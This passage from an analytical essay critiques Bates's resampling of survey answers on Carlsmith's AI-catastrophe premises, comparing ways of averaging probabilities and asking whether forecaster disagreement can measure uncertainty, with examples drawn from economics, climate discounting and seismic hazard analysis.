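Bates had decided to treat the survey as his main analysis before he saw the results. He then ran the same procedure on the answers from Carlsmith and the ten reviewers, to check whether the survey's faults were producing the skew. He left those answers unchanged, so the question is again about a catastrophe by 2070. Low-risk estimates were again much more common than high-risk ones. This is useful evidence, because the reviewers had read a long report closely before answering and most of the survey's design faults don't apply to them. But with only eleven people, any one of them supplies at least one of the six answers in about 44% of the synthetic estimates, compared with about 13% in a survey of 42.

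For another run, which he called Modified Carlsmith, Bates tried to convert the eleven sets of answers to the Future Fund's question. He set the first premise to 100%, since the fund's question takes AGI as given, and multiplied the odds on every other premise by 1.5. Applied to Carlsmith's own estimates, the steps are:

| Premise | Original estimate | Odds | Odds × 1.5 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
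| 1 | 65% | | | 100% (fixed) |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.67 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 1.86 | 2.79 | 73.6% |
| 5 | 40% | 0.67 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 19 | 28.5 | 96.6% |

The new estimates multiply to about 15%, which is the Future Fund's figure. Bates chose the multiplier to get this match and admits that it has "no methodological justification". When he resampled the adjusted answers, between 35% and 40% of the estimates fell below 3%, and a separate run on the survey's self-described experts gave a share in the same range. A large share of the distribution still lies at very low risk in both runs, but the claim that most of it does depends on using the full survey.

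Another team, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, got a similarly shaped distribution using a different method. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, they fitted a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, to the reviewers' answers for each premise. Each fitted distribution had the same median as the reviewers' answers and the same variance in log odds. They then drew independently from the six distributions and multiplied the draws. Half of the resulting distribution lies below 1%, and about a tenth lies above 15%.

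A fitted curve fills the gaps between a dozen scattered answers, but it can also produce values more extreme than any reviewer gave. Resampling draws only the exact values recorded, so it never goes beyond them but leaves the gaps empty. The choice of curve also needs checking against the data. Bates tried fitting his survey answers with beta distributions, a common family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and the usual quick method gave implausible shapes. The low tail appears under both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't come from resampling's reliance on exact values. This isn't fully independent support, though, since the reviewers' answers are largely the same ones Bates used and both methods draw a value for each premise separately.

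*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* interprets its curve as showing a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.15% median it reports for the reviewers' own estimates. The curve describes synthetic estimates, most of which no expert gave.

### The control run

Bates also tested whether his spreadsheet would produce a skew from answers that hardly differed. He made 20 copies of Carlsmith's own estimates, changed each number at random by no more than 1%, and resampled from the copies as if they came from 20 forecasters. The resulting distribution was concentrated almost exactly at the risk given by Carlsmith's point estimates, with no low tail. Bates attributes its slight width to the smoothing he applied to his charts.

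The control run could hardly have produced a different result. Lowering all six of Carlsmith's estimates by one percentage point reduces their product from 5.1% to 4.6%, and raising them all by one point increases it to 5.7%, so every synthetic estimate must lie between those limits. The run is still worth doing because it would reveal a formula error, such as picking from the wrong column or multiplying by a premise twice. It shows that the skew depends on disagreement, which the algebra already implied, but it doesn't test whether the method handles disagreement correctly.

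*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* starts from Carlsmith's estimates with no spread, whose product is 5%, and then gradually widens all six curves together while holding each median fixed. The median of the product falls steadily, to about 0.75% at the widest spread plotted. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much spread the analyst puts in, and an analyst who overstates the disagreement will also overstate how often the risk is low.

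A stricter control would use forecasters who disagree about the premises but agree about the total. Suppose one forecaster answers 10% and 90% to a chain of two premises, and another answers 90% and 10%. Both put the overall risk at 9%. Resampling the answers to each premise separately gives 9% half the time, 1% a quarter of the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The low-risk share at 3% is therefore 25%, although neither forecaster puts the risk below 9%.

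## Reading the result: low-risk share, mean and pooled odds

Bates's survey gives three totals for the risk of an AI catastrophe: 18.7%, 9.65% and 1.6%. All three come from the same 42 people's answers, but they differ in the kind of average Bates took and whether he took it before or after multiplying. The choice mattered for his contest entry because the Future Fund offered nothing for an estimate of 9.65% and $1.5 million for one that persuaded it to lower its own estimate below 3%.

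### Where the three totals come from

The 18.7% is the product of the six averages in the survey table, each a geometric mean of odds, and involves no resampling. The other two totals summarise the 5,000 synthetic estimates, whose arithmetic mean is 9.65% and whose geometric mean of odds is 1.6%. The 1.6% is approximate because Bates's spreadsheet couldn't compute a 5,000th root. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and then exponentiating would have avoided the problem.

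The table shows these figures alongside the same summaries for the earlier example with forecasters A, B and C. In that example, the pooled answers to the three premises are 64.2%, 37.3% and 56.7%, which multiply to 13.6%.

| Summary | Bates's survey | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the odds for each premise, then multiply | 18.7% | 13.6% |
| Arithmetic mean of the synthetic estimates | 9.65% | 14.4% |
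| Geometric mean of odds of the synthetic estimates | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Median of the synthetic estimates | just under 3% | 9% |
| Low-risk share at 3% | about half | about 30% |

The geometric mean of odds produces both the highest total in the survey and the lowest, depending on whether it is applied before or after the answers are multiplied. Answers near 0% or 100% move it more than they move the arithmetic mean. For answers of 50% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 74.5% and the pooled figure is 90.9%. Most answers in the survey were fairly high, so pooling them question by question raised the total. After multiplication almost every estimate is low, so pooling lowers the total.

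Between the 18.7% and 1.6% estimates, Bates took uncertainty into account and also moved the averaging from before the multiplication to after it. He presents the fall as the effect of uncertainty, but the order of the steps also changes the result with the kind of average he used. With the arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference and the fall disappears.

### Why resampling does not lower the mean

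Take two premises and *n* forecasters, and write p[i, 1] for forecaster i's answer to premise 1 and p[h, 2] for forecaster h's answer to premise 2. Independent resampling makes all n² pairs equally likely, so the mean of the products is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σₕ p[i, 1] × p[h, 2] = (1/n) Σᵢ p[i, 1] × (1/n) Σₕ p[h, 2].

The double sum factors because every answer to premise 1 is paired with every answer to premise 2 equally often. The right-hand side is the mean answer to premise 1 times the mean answer to premise 2, and each further premise multiplies this by its own mean answer. For A, B and C, the mean answers to the three premises are 60%, 45% and 53.3%. Their product is 14.4%, the same as the mean of all 27 synthetic estimates.

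One commenter pointed this out to Bates and asked him to try it on the survey. Multiplying the questions' arithmetic means together gave him 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. He attributed the gap to missing answers, but random noise would be enough to explain it. About 5% of the estimates were 50% or higher, so their standard deviation is at least 9 percentage points. The standard error of a mean over 5,000 runs is then at least 0.13 points, which is more than the 0.09-point gap.

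So nobody needs a simulation to find the mean. What the simulation adds is the shape of the distribution, including the median and the low-risk share. (The identity also says nothing about the mean of the individual products, which can be quite different if each person's answers are correlated.)

Another commenter asked Bates how anyone could accept answers like the survey's and still end up at 1.6%. He replied that most respondents were wrong, because they had given single numbers where they should have been uncertain, and uncertainty about the steps in a chain makes low results more likely.

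Uncertainty about the probabilities of the premises can lower the median of their product without changing the mean. Suppose someone answers 60% to each of two premises but thinks that each probability is, independently, equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The four possible products are 9%, 27%, 27% and 81%. Three of the four are below the 36% that the single answers give, so the median is lower, at 27%, but the mean is still 36%.

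Uncertainty would lower the mean only if people's single answers were higher than the means of their own probability distributions. This could happen if they report the value they find most likely and overlook a long tail of lower values. That explanation is plausible, but Bates's survey can't confirm it because it collected only one number per question.

### Where the analogy with the Fermi paradox breaks

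The result for aliens was different because Sandberg and colleagues were averaging something else. Write E for the average over everything the unknown quantity might be, N for the expected number of civilisations and R for the risk of catastrophe:

P(empty galaxy) = E[e⁻ᴺ], but P(catastrophe) = E[R].

Spreading out N in the toy case made an empty galaxy far more likely without changing the mean of N, because the function e⁻ᴺ is curved.

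The formula is linear in the risk R, so the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether R is certainly 10% or equally likely to be 0% or 20%. One of Bates's critics made the same point by adapting Scott Alexander's coin example. If God flips a coin to decide whether humanity faces a 3% or a 33% risk of extinction, people who haven't seen the coin face an 18% risk, and that mean isn't misleading.

An analyst can still lower the mean by widening the spread, depending on what stays fixed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* keeps the median of each premise fixed. Widening a bell curve in log odds around a median above 50% lowers the mean for that premise, because the probability has more room to fall than to rise. The mean of the whole chain then falls too. This happens because the average answer to the premise has changed, not because of the spread itself, so the analyst has to defend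 that change.

### Which average to use

Several people objected to the 1.6% by applying the law of total probability. An early version of Bates's results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Even if the risk is zero in all other worlds, the total chance of catastrophe is at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.66%, so it cannot be 1.6% if Bates's interpretation of the distribution is right. He also says that about 5% of the estimates are at 50% or higher, which raises the minimum to roughly 3.4%, above the prize threshold.

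Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the judging, put the objection in terms of bets. In his simplest case, a fair coin decides whether the next coin to be tossed has a 99% or a 1% chance of heads. Both averages correctly give 50% here, so he offered a lopsided version:

1. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and nobody knows which.
2. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and otherwise loses $20.
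3. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%.
4. The arithmetic mean is 25%, at which the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5.
5. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, at which the bet looks like a loss of $11.

Taking the bet is correct, because someone who played it many times, with a new coin B each time, would win a quarter of the games and make about $5 a game. Beckstead had defined the fund's probabilities as fair betting odds, so the bet is an objection to 1.6% as an answer to the contest's question.

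The case for pooling odds concerns how to combine several people's forecasts of one event. Jaime Sevilla, whose guide to the subject Bates relied on, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. One of his reasons is that it satisfies external Bayesianity, which means that if all the forecasters agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, the result should be the same whether they update before or after pooling.

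Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. Evidence then arrives that both consider ten times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. They update to 52.6% and 9.2%.

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30.9% | 36.8% |

Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply to this objection that the evidence also shows which forecaster to trust more. If the evidence is certain to appear when the event is coming and has a 10% chance of appearing otherwise, the forecaster at 10% gave it a 19% chance of appearing and the forecaster at 1% gave it 10.9%. Reweighting the two in that ratio raises the average from 30.9% to 36.8%, which removes the mismatch. This is a good reply, but it requires someone to keep track of the weights.

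Sevilla's other main reason is empirical. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several averages on 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, and pooling odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Pooled odds also beat the arithmetic mean in an analysis of 847 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.130 against 0.138. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122, a larger gain than switching to pooled odds.

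Tests on AI forecasters show less of a difference between methods of combining forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, combined the forecasts of its three best models. Pooling the odds scored 0.194 and taking the median scored 0.197, each with a margin of error of more than 0.02. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which averages repeated runs of an AI forecaster, averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities, but it was less affected by failed runs. When the forecast should be about 95%, one failed run in five lowers the arithmetic mean by about nine percentage points and the log-odds average by only about four.

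All these tests scored forecasts of events that people could later check, and none scored products of answers drawn from different people. They give some support to pooling odds across Bates's 42 respondents, but not to any particular way of averaging over 5,000 synthetic worlds.

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, doubts that pooling odds is a good default even for people's forecasts. He imagines a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with some unknown probability. One expert puts the probability at 10% and another at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25. Pooling the odds gives about 1%, which makes it worth only about 5. Ord thinks the gamble is the better choice. However large the prize, pooling the odds would make the gamble look worthless if the sceptic's probability were low enough, even though the other expert still says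 10%.

Ord also gives a case in which the spread between estimates does matter. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, and the question is how long it will last. Its expected lifetime is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 years if the second is, for an average of 505. Using the mean probability of 5.05% instead gives just under 20 years, and pooling the odds gives about 100. Expected lifetime, like the chance of an empty galaxy, is a curved function of its inputs, so averaging the risks first gives a different answer. Ord recommends working out the quantity of interest for each possibility before averaging.

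*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another problem with pooling odds, which is that the resulting probabilities may not add to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and that each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of an outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the alternatives. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third.

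A commenter on that essay defends pooling with a simulation in which well-calibrated experts each watch the same evidence build up, stop at a random moment and make a forecast. Pooling odds does better than the arithmetic mean because the more extreme forecasts tend to come from the experts who watched longest. Whether it would do better in Bates's survey depends on whether the people with very low answers know more than the others, and we can't tell that from the averages alone.

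Specifying how the numbers arose resolves much of this dispute. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Pooling odds is right when, for instance, two reports repeat the same evidence or share the same distortion. Neither rule is right if the reports rest on independent evidence. If two experts start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that moves them to 25%, their combined estimate should be 10%, but both rules give 25%.

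If the synthetic estimates describe worlds that people might be living in, exactly one of them applies, and the correct summary is the arithmetic mean. Sevilla also recommends the mean of probabilities for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

Rheingans-Yoo proposed a compromise that uses both averages. The analyst pools people's answers to each premise by odds, puts a distribution around each pooled answer to represent the remaining uncertainty, multiplies the probabilities across premises, and takes the arithmetic mean of the results. This is sensible, but the answer depends on how wide the analyst makes those distributions. With no spread, Bates's survey gives 18.7%. If each distribution reproduces the respondents' answers, the result returns to about 9.7%, still well above 1.6%.

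### What a probability of a probability means

The low-risk share avoids the dispute over averages because it only counts how many estimates fall below a threshold. But it relies on statements such as "there is a 50% chance that the risk is below 3%", and it isn't obvious what the 50% refers to. Several critics told Bates that such a statement reduces to a single probability once you do the calculation.

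Perhaps the inner probability is an objective chance, like the unknown bias of a coin. Judea Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, considers a two-stage lottery in which one random draw sets an event's probability and a second decides whether the event happens. A rational person betting on a single event would act exactly as if the lottery had only one stage, with the average as its probability. The two stages would matter over many tosses of the same coin, because the early tosses would give evidence about its bias. But an existential catastrophe happens at most once, and it is hard to say what physical process would correspond to the coin.

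Henry Kyburg reaches a similar conclusion in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013). If both levels are the same kind of probability, they combine automatically into one joint distribution, and the probability that matters for decisions is the one used to compute expectations. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why anyone should be certain about the probabilities of different distributions while remaining uncertain about the distributions themselves. The same question applies to Bates's method, which treats the probability of each premise as deeply uncertain but takes it as certain that every respondent has the same chance of supplying it.

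Pearl prefers a different reading, which he takes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A person is unsure of a probability when they might learn things, which Pearl calls contingencies, that would change it. His example is a coin from a dishonest gambler, which has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 50%, as for an ordinary coin, but it could change if somebody finds out how the gambler made the coin. On this reading, a distribution over probabilities describes what a person expects to believe after learning something specific, and its average must equal what they believe now. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) expresses the same idea in modern terms by treating higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations, which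 come entirely from the original model.

This rescues the idea of a low-risk world, but at a price. De Finetti warned that by choosing the contingencies cleverly, a person can produce any distribution they like around the same probability. Rheingans-Yoo illustrates this with a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball. Someone could set up urns in two stages to match any of these descriptions:

| Possible risks after the first stage | Average risk | Low-risk share at 3% |
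|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 9.9%, 50% chance of 10.1% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% chance of 1%, 50% chance of 19% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 99.1% | 10% | 90% |

The low-risk share can be almost anything until the analyst specifies the first stage. In the extreme case, the first stage reveals whether the catastrophe happens. Every world then has a risk of 0% or 100%, so an overall risk of 10% gives a low-risk share of 90%.

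Bates gives an example with a clear first stage. A house buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% annual risk of fire. A builder then explains that any house wired by an electrician called Smith has a 50% risk, and that the others have about 1%. The buyer can now try to find out whether Smith wired the house, and the answer would change what they do.

His survey has no equivalent of Smith. The first stage randomly picks a respondent for each question, which doesn't correspond to anything someone could discover about AI. Another commenter illustrated the problem with two imaginary respondents. One thinks humanity's survival depends on a literal coin toss in 2040. The other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and can't tell which. Both would answer 50%, and resampling would treat them identically, although only the second believes there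 might be a low-risk world to discover.

### Bates's reply

Bates conceded much of this. He only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and he withdrew a footnote that had tried to justify it by the way a bet is scored. He saw no principled reason to choose either average for this purpose. The contest's rules let entrants use their own conception of probability, and he said his real disagreement with the Future Fund was about relying on summary figures at all. In the essay he compares this to a shop ordering trousers on the basis that the average person has 1.97 legs. The shop needs to know how many customers have two legs and how many have one, and he thinks a funder likewise needs to know how likely the high-risk and low-risk worlds are.

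The reply works for part of his essay. About half of the synthetic estimates are below 3% whichever average is used, and a funder might well want different plans for different worlds. But the essay also concludes that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts believe, and that claim depends on the 1.6%. Anyone quoting the low-risk share from this survey should also give the mean, about 9.7%. The 5% or so of estimates at 50% or higher account for at least a quarter of that mean, yet changing them all to 4% would leave the low-risk share the same.

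## Checking whether disagreement can stand in for uncertainty

Before averaging anything, Bates used the differences between 42 people's answers to measure how uncertain anyone should be about each premise. Sandberg and colleagues had done the same with published estimates for the Drake equation, though they could also rely on their own assessment of the evidence. Whether disagreement can reasonably stand in for uncertainty depends on why the forecasters differ, which cannot be determined from their answers alone.

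### Three explanations for the same spread

Suppose that the 42 answers to each question, converted to log odds, have a standard deviation of 1.5. The survey's average probability that AI's power grows until humanity loses control was 57%. The range within one standard deviation of that average is about 23% to 86%.

If exactly one forecaster has the right probability and nobody knows which, the analyst's uncertainty is the list of answers with equal weight on each, and its standard deviation is 1.5. Asking another thousand people would add answers to the list without reducing their spread. Resampling treats each premise this way.

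Or the forecasters may all be estimating the same quantity with independent errors, like 42 people weighing one parcel on inaccurate scales. Their errors mostly cancel when the analyst averages the log odds, and the remaining uncertainty is the standard error, 1.5/√42, or about 0.23. The range around 57% shrinks to between 51% and 63%, and more respondents would shrink it further.

The forecasters may also share an error, as they would if all the scales came from one factory and read heavy. In log odds,

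answer = truth + shared error + personal error.

If the shared error has standard deviation β and the personal errors have standard deviation σ, the average of *n* answers is typically off by √(β² + σ²/n). With β = 2 and σ = 1.5, that is about 2.01 for 42 people, so the range around 57% becomes 15% to 91%. The answers still have a spread of only 1.5, because a shared error moves them all by the same amount.

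The table shows the results of applying each explanation to the whole chain. For each explanation, we put a bell curve in log odds around each of the six survey averages, with the width that the explanation implies, and multiply independent draws from the six curves.

| Why the forecasters differ | Uncertainty about each premise | Range around the 57% answer | Low-risk share at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
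| One of them is right | 1.5 | 23% to 86% | just over 20% |
| Independent errors | 0.23 | 51% to 63% | practically zero |
| Shared error of 2, plus personal errors | 2.01 | 15% to 91% | roughly 40% |

With independent errors, about two-thirds of the products fall between 16% and 22%, and no low-risk worlds remain. Bates's real answers gave a low-risk share of about half, so they must be more spread out than the answers in this example or have longer low tails. But the example's answers can give a low-risk share anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on an assumption the survey can't test.

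The spread is the right size when √(β² + σ²/n) equals σ. This requires β² = σ²(1 − 1/n), so the shared error has to be about as large as the typical personal error. Anyone who believes in a shared error and still uses the spread as the uncertainty is assuming that the two are roughly equal.

Bates's respondents are unlikely to have made fully independent errors, because he recruited them from three overlapping online communities whose members read many of the same essays. It is also unlikely that exactly one respondent gave the right number for a premise, since it's possible that none did. A mixture of shared and personal errors seems the most realistic explanation, but it also makes the size of the uncertainty hardest to determine. Respondents also read "alignment" differently, so part of the spread may not be error, and a clearer question would fix that part.

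### The two respondents who answer 50%

Forecasters can also show no disagreement when they are all deeply uncertain. In the commenter's example discussed earlier, two respondents both answer 50%, one because they think the risk is a coin toss and the other because they are torn between a risk of 1% and a risk of 99%. If a one-question survey were filled with copies of these respondents, every answer would be 50%, and the method would miss the second type's uncertainty about the risk.

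| The 42 respondents | Answers recorded | Low-risk share from resampling | Low-risk share they believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expect a coin toss | 42 answers of 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All are torn between 1% and 99% | 42 answers of 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half are sure of 1%, half are sure of 99% | 21 answers of 1%, 21 of 99% | 50% | 100% for half of them, 0% for the others |

The first two groups give identical answers, so no analysis of those answers could tell the groups apart. Resampling gives the right result for the respondents who expect a coin toss, but it leaves out every low-risk world that the torn respondents consider possible. Those worlds appear in the resampled results only for the last group, whose members have no doubts.

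The commenter suspected that most real respondents are like the torn one, but that the method makes most sense if they are all like the one expecting a coin toss. Bates had deliberately not asked respondents for distributions, because he planned to generate them himself by resampling. He later listed this omission among the survey's weaknesses.

### Economic forecasters

Economists can check whether disagreement can stand in for uncertainty because some of their surveys collect data on both. The survey that the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began in 1968 asked professional forecasters for point forecasts and for the probabilities that inflation would fall in various ranges. In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the spread of the point forecasts with the width of each forecaster's probability distribution. The spread tended to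 understate the uncertainty that forecasters reported.

The two quantities fit together in an identity. If an analyst averages the forecasters' distributions into one, the variance of the result is

(average of the individual variances) + (variance of the individual means).

The second term is disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects inflation of 2% and another expects 3%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average individual variance is 1 and the disagreement is 0.25, so the averaged distribution has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Someone who saw only the two central figures would infer a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

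*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) applies this identity to the European Central Bank's survey, in which every respondent assigns probabilities to the same grid of outcomes. It calculates each statistic separately for each forecaster's distribution and then averages the results, which keeps disagreement out of its measure of uncertainty. Bates's survey recorded nothing that corresponds to the individual variances, so his analysis has only the disagreement term.

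In 2010, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng worked out what determines the gap. They split each forecaster's error into a part common to everyone, caused by shocks that nobody foresaw, and a part specific to that forecaster. Averaged over forecasters, this gives

U = D + σ²_λ,

where U is the uncertainty of a typical forecaster, D is disagreement and σ²_λ is the variance that forecasters expect from the common shocks between now and the date of the outcome. This is the shared-error explanation again, with σ²_λ in place of β². (U is the uncertainty of one forecaster. For the average forecast, the personal errors partly cancel and D counts for less.)

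Disagreement is therefore a good proxy for uncertainty when the common shocks are small, as they are over a short horizon in a stable economy. It understates uncertainty more as the horizon lengthens and the environment becomes less stable. Forecasts of AI catastrophe cover several decades or more, and they concern a technology that has changed a great deal in the few years since Bates ran his survey. On Lahiri and Sheng's account, these are about the worst conditions for using the proxy.

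Disagreement can even move in the opposite direction from uncertainty. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a "stale-consensus effect", in which forecasters with old information drift towards the same long-run average. Take a quantity that keeps 90% of its distance from its average each month, and two forecasters whose information is one month apart. Measure everything as a fraction of the quantity's long-run variance:

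| Age of the two forecasters' information | Expected squared gap between their forecasts | Uncertainty of the better-informed one |
|---|---|---|
| Current and 1 month old | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10 and 11 months old | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The disagreement falls to about an eighth of its earlier level, even though the better-informed forecaster, who used to know the value, now knows little more than its long-run average. Similarly, a group that relies on one old report could agree closely about AI because its members have no newer information to disagree about.

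Some evidence supports using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. William Bomberger tested it in 1996 and found that disagreement tended to be higher when forecasts were less reliable. Economists still use it, often alongside other imperfect measures such as stock market volatility and newspaper coverage of economic uncertainty. Disagreement can be a decent guide to whether this year is more uncertain than last year, but Bates needed it to measure the amount of uncertainty in a single survey, which is much harder.

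### Two thousand economists and the discount rate

The closest precedent for Bates's method comes from climate economics, where the same step was disputed. A discount rate converts future costs and benefits into present value. Over long periods, the choice of rate can largely determine the result, since £1 a century from now is worth about fifty times as much today at 1% as at 5%.

In 2001, Martin Weitzman published a survey of economists with doctorates, who had answered an emailed question about the real interest rate to use for projects that limit climate change. He received 2,160 replies, ranging from −3% to +27%. He then treated the replies as a distribution of possible rates and averaged the present values that they implied. With rates r₁ to rₙ, the combined rate R for a payment H years away satisfies

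e^(−H·R) = (1/n) Σ e^(−H·rᵢ).

This has the same curved form as the chance of an empty galaxy, so the spread affects the answer. If two experts say 3% and 5%, the combined rate is 4.0% for a payment next year and 3.2% for one in 400 years. If they say 1% and 7%, the rate still starts at 4.0% but falls to 1.2%, because the expert at 7% gives the distant payment almost no value, so the average comes almost entirely from the expert at 1%. The method gives 4.0% at one year, 2.4% at a century and 1.3% at 400 years when fitted to Weitzman's replies. The result influenced governments, several of which now recommend lower rates for more distant effects.

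Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, pointed out that the economists could have read the question in two ways. Some may have given an ethical view of how much weight future generations deserve. Differences of that kind don't shrink as the survey grows, so using the full spread is defensible, though still open to dispute. (Majority voting, for instance, would simply pick the median rate.) Others may have been forecasting future interest rates. Their answers are then estimates of one number that everybody will eventually be able to look up, and each extra expert adds information about it. If the experts' errors are independent and unbiased, with standard deviation σ, the combined rate is

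R = (average reply) − ½ × σ² × H/n.

The *n* in the last term comes from using the standard error instead of the standard deviation. The curve fitted to Weitzman's replies has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. With 2,160 independent experts, the combined rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point over 400 years.

Real experts aren't independent, so Freeman and Groom replaced *n* with an effective number, meaning the number of truly independent experts whose answers would carry as much information. They tried values from 1,000 down to 12. Even at 12, the rate for 400 years was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. The effect on present values was large:

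| | Weitzman's method | Forecasts worth 12 independent experts | Constant 4% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 | $5.71 |
| Benefits of Britain's HS2 rail link | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion | £14.0 billion |
| Decommissioning 19 closed UK nuclear power stations | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion | £39.1 billion |
| The same decommissioning costs, 50 years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion | £5.3 billion |

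Weitzman's method triples the cost of carbon, using replies that nobody disputes.

Twelve sounds like a very cautious floor for a survey of more than 2,000 people, and Freeman and Groom reach it by assuming a correlation of almost 99% between experts who are next to each other when ranked by their answers. But the floor looks less cautious under a simpler assumption. If any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ, the effective number is

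n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and a correlation of only about 8% brings 2,160 down to 12. For Bates's 42 respondents, a correlation of 30% leaves an effective number of about three. If their answers had a spread of 1.5 in log odds, the uncertainty about the truth would then be about 1.0, or two-thirds of the spread. At 50% it would be slightly larger than the spread.

Weitzman didn't ask the economists how they arrived at their replies, so the correlation could not be estimated from his data. Bates's survey has the same gap. It also mixes the two kinds of question that Freeman and Groom separate. Whether AI's power grows until humanity loses control is a forecast, so information from more people should help. But whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what people value about the future, and a larger survey might only measure disagreement about those values more precisely.

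A later survey of discounting experts shows that asking each expert only for the best rate can miss broad agreement about which rates are acceptable. The experts disagreed about both the procedure and the best rate, but more than three-quarters could accept the median recommendation of 2%, and over 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

### Earthquake engineers

Engineers who design dams and power stations need the probability that earthquake shaking at a site will exceed some level. They build a logic tree in which each branching point is a modelling choice, such as how often large earthquakes occur. Experts assign weights to the alternatives. Each path through the tree gives an estimate of the probability, so the tree produces a distribution of probabilities much like Bates's.

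In 2005, seismic hazard analysts argued about what to do with that distribution. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured percentiles, which show how far the alternatives differ. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* replied that the mean is always preferable if a decision needs one number. Musson (2005), in *Against fractiles*, also rejected percentiles, arguing that the mean hazard simply is the hazard. Practitioners now mostly use the mean. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, quotes a recent textbook that calls it "the nearly universal choice".

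In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva defend the full distribution with an example about two boys and five biased coins. Tim's coins land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom's land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. They think a seismic site is like the second case because it has one true frequency, which the mean will almost certainly miss.

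They are right about the frequency, but, as in Pearl's two-stage lottery, someone who doesn't know which coin it is should still give the next toss a probability of 54%. Earthquakes strong enough to matter at a site recur, though rarely, so engineers can in principle test an estimate of their frequency, which nobody can do for an existential catastrophe.

Both sides also need the experts' alternatives to represent the uncertainty properly. Branch weights can be treated as ordinary probabilities only if the branches cover every possibility without overlapping, and *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) calls it questionable whether they can in practice. Musson's *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* (2012) answers that this kind of objection matters only to someone who thinks a branch can be "true". Marzocchi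 and colleagues don't require the branches to cover every possibility without overlapping. They treat the alternatives as a sample from a wider distribution, which the analyst has to infer, and they adjust the weights for models that resemble each other. This fits a survey of forecasters better than assuming that one of them is exactly right, but it requires an unbiased sample, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are unlikely to be one.

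Percentiles have another weakness, which also affects the low-risk share. An engineer can model the earthquakes around a site as random, or as coming from faults whose number and position are unknown. If little is known about the faults, both models give about the same mean hazard. The model with unknown faults gives a much wider spread of percentiles because it treats the same uncertainty as ignorance instead of chance.

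### The case for using the spread anyway

In 2022, nobody had a better measure of uncertainty about Carlsmith's premises than the disagreement among forecasters. The usual alternative was to multiply single numbers as if they were exact, which they certainly were not. Bates compared the problem with cancer trials, where a new drug may be estimated to be 50% better than its rivals while the 95% confidence interval still includes no benefit or even some harm. He thought it would be quite radical to claim that we know nearly every step towards an AI catastrophe more precisely than that.

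I find this persuasive as an argument for wide uncertainty, and the evidence from economics adds to it.

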